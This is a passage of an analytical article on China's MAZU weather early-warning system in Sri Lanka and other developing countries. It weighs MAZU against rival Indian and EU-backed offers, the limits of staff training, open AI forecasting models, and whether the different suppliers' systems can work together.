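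China has trained nearly 1,000 meteorological professionals from more than 100 developing countries since 2023, according to People's Daily Online. That averages fewer than ten per country. The CMA plans to train another 2,000 people over three years and to fund 100 scholarships and 50 visiting scholars, according to Zhao. Staff turnover could undo much of the benefit of this training. If a fifth of the trained staff leave each year, only about half will remain after three years.

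Repeated local training would help more than a single course in China. Mongolia has had several rounds of practical training in Ulaanbaatar, followed by online courses, according to Choirombat, a vice-president of the Mongolian University of Science and Technology, quoted by Xinhua. A good test of independence would be whether Mongolian forecasters can change a warning threshold or replace a faulty data source without calling the developers.

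### Rival offers

Countries have alternatives to MAZU. India plans to help Sri Lanka build a nationwide system that sends emergency alerts to mobile phones, even without an internet connection, according to Daily FT's *India to help Sri Lanka build countrywide disaster early warning system* (2026). The project is part of a $450 million package that India announced after Cyclone Ditwah, and Indian grants are expected to pay for it. Indian specialists visited in March 2026 to work with Sri Lankan agencies.

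MAZU mainly helps the Department of Meteorology forecast hazards and draft warnings, while India's system would help the Disaster Management Centre deliver alerts. The two could work well together if warnings can pass directly from one to the other. India's project also includes a legal framework for operating the alerts, which matters because the two agencies need to agree on who can send an alert.

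A third offer followed ten days after the Chinese delivery. On 11 November, Lanka Business Online's *Sri Lanka strengthens disaster preparedness through new EU-supported UNDP initiative* (2026) reported a UN Development Programme project supported by the European Union. Having several partners makes Sri Lanka less dependent on any one of them, but each new project needs staff time.

Openly available AI models give a weather service more control. It can run one on its own or rented computers, keep its data in the country, and continue using the model if the developer stops supporting it. But the Kenyan team's results in ECMWF's competition showed that a cheap model isn't enough. The service must also obtain starting data, correct local errors and turn the output into warnings.

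For a small service without AI engineers, MAZU's ready-made maps and training are probably more practical than running an open model. A larger service could run an open model alongside MAZU and use each to check the other. The code for Fengqing, MAZU's main global model, is also public, so a country with enough expertise could eventually run its own copy.

Using several suppliers works only if their products are compatible. If China, India and the European Union each provide a separate screen, forecasters in Colombo could find useful information scattered across different workstations, the problem Bashir described in Pakistan.
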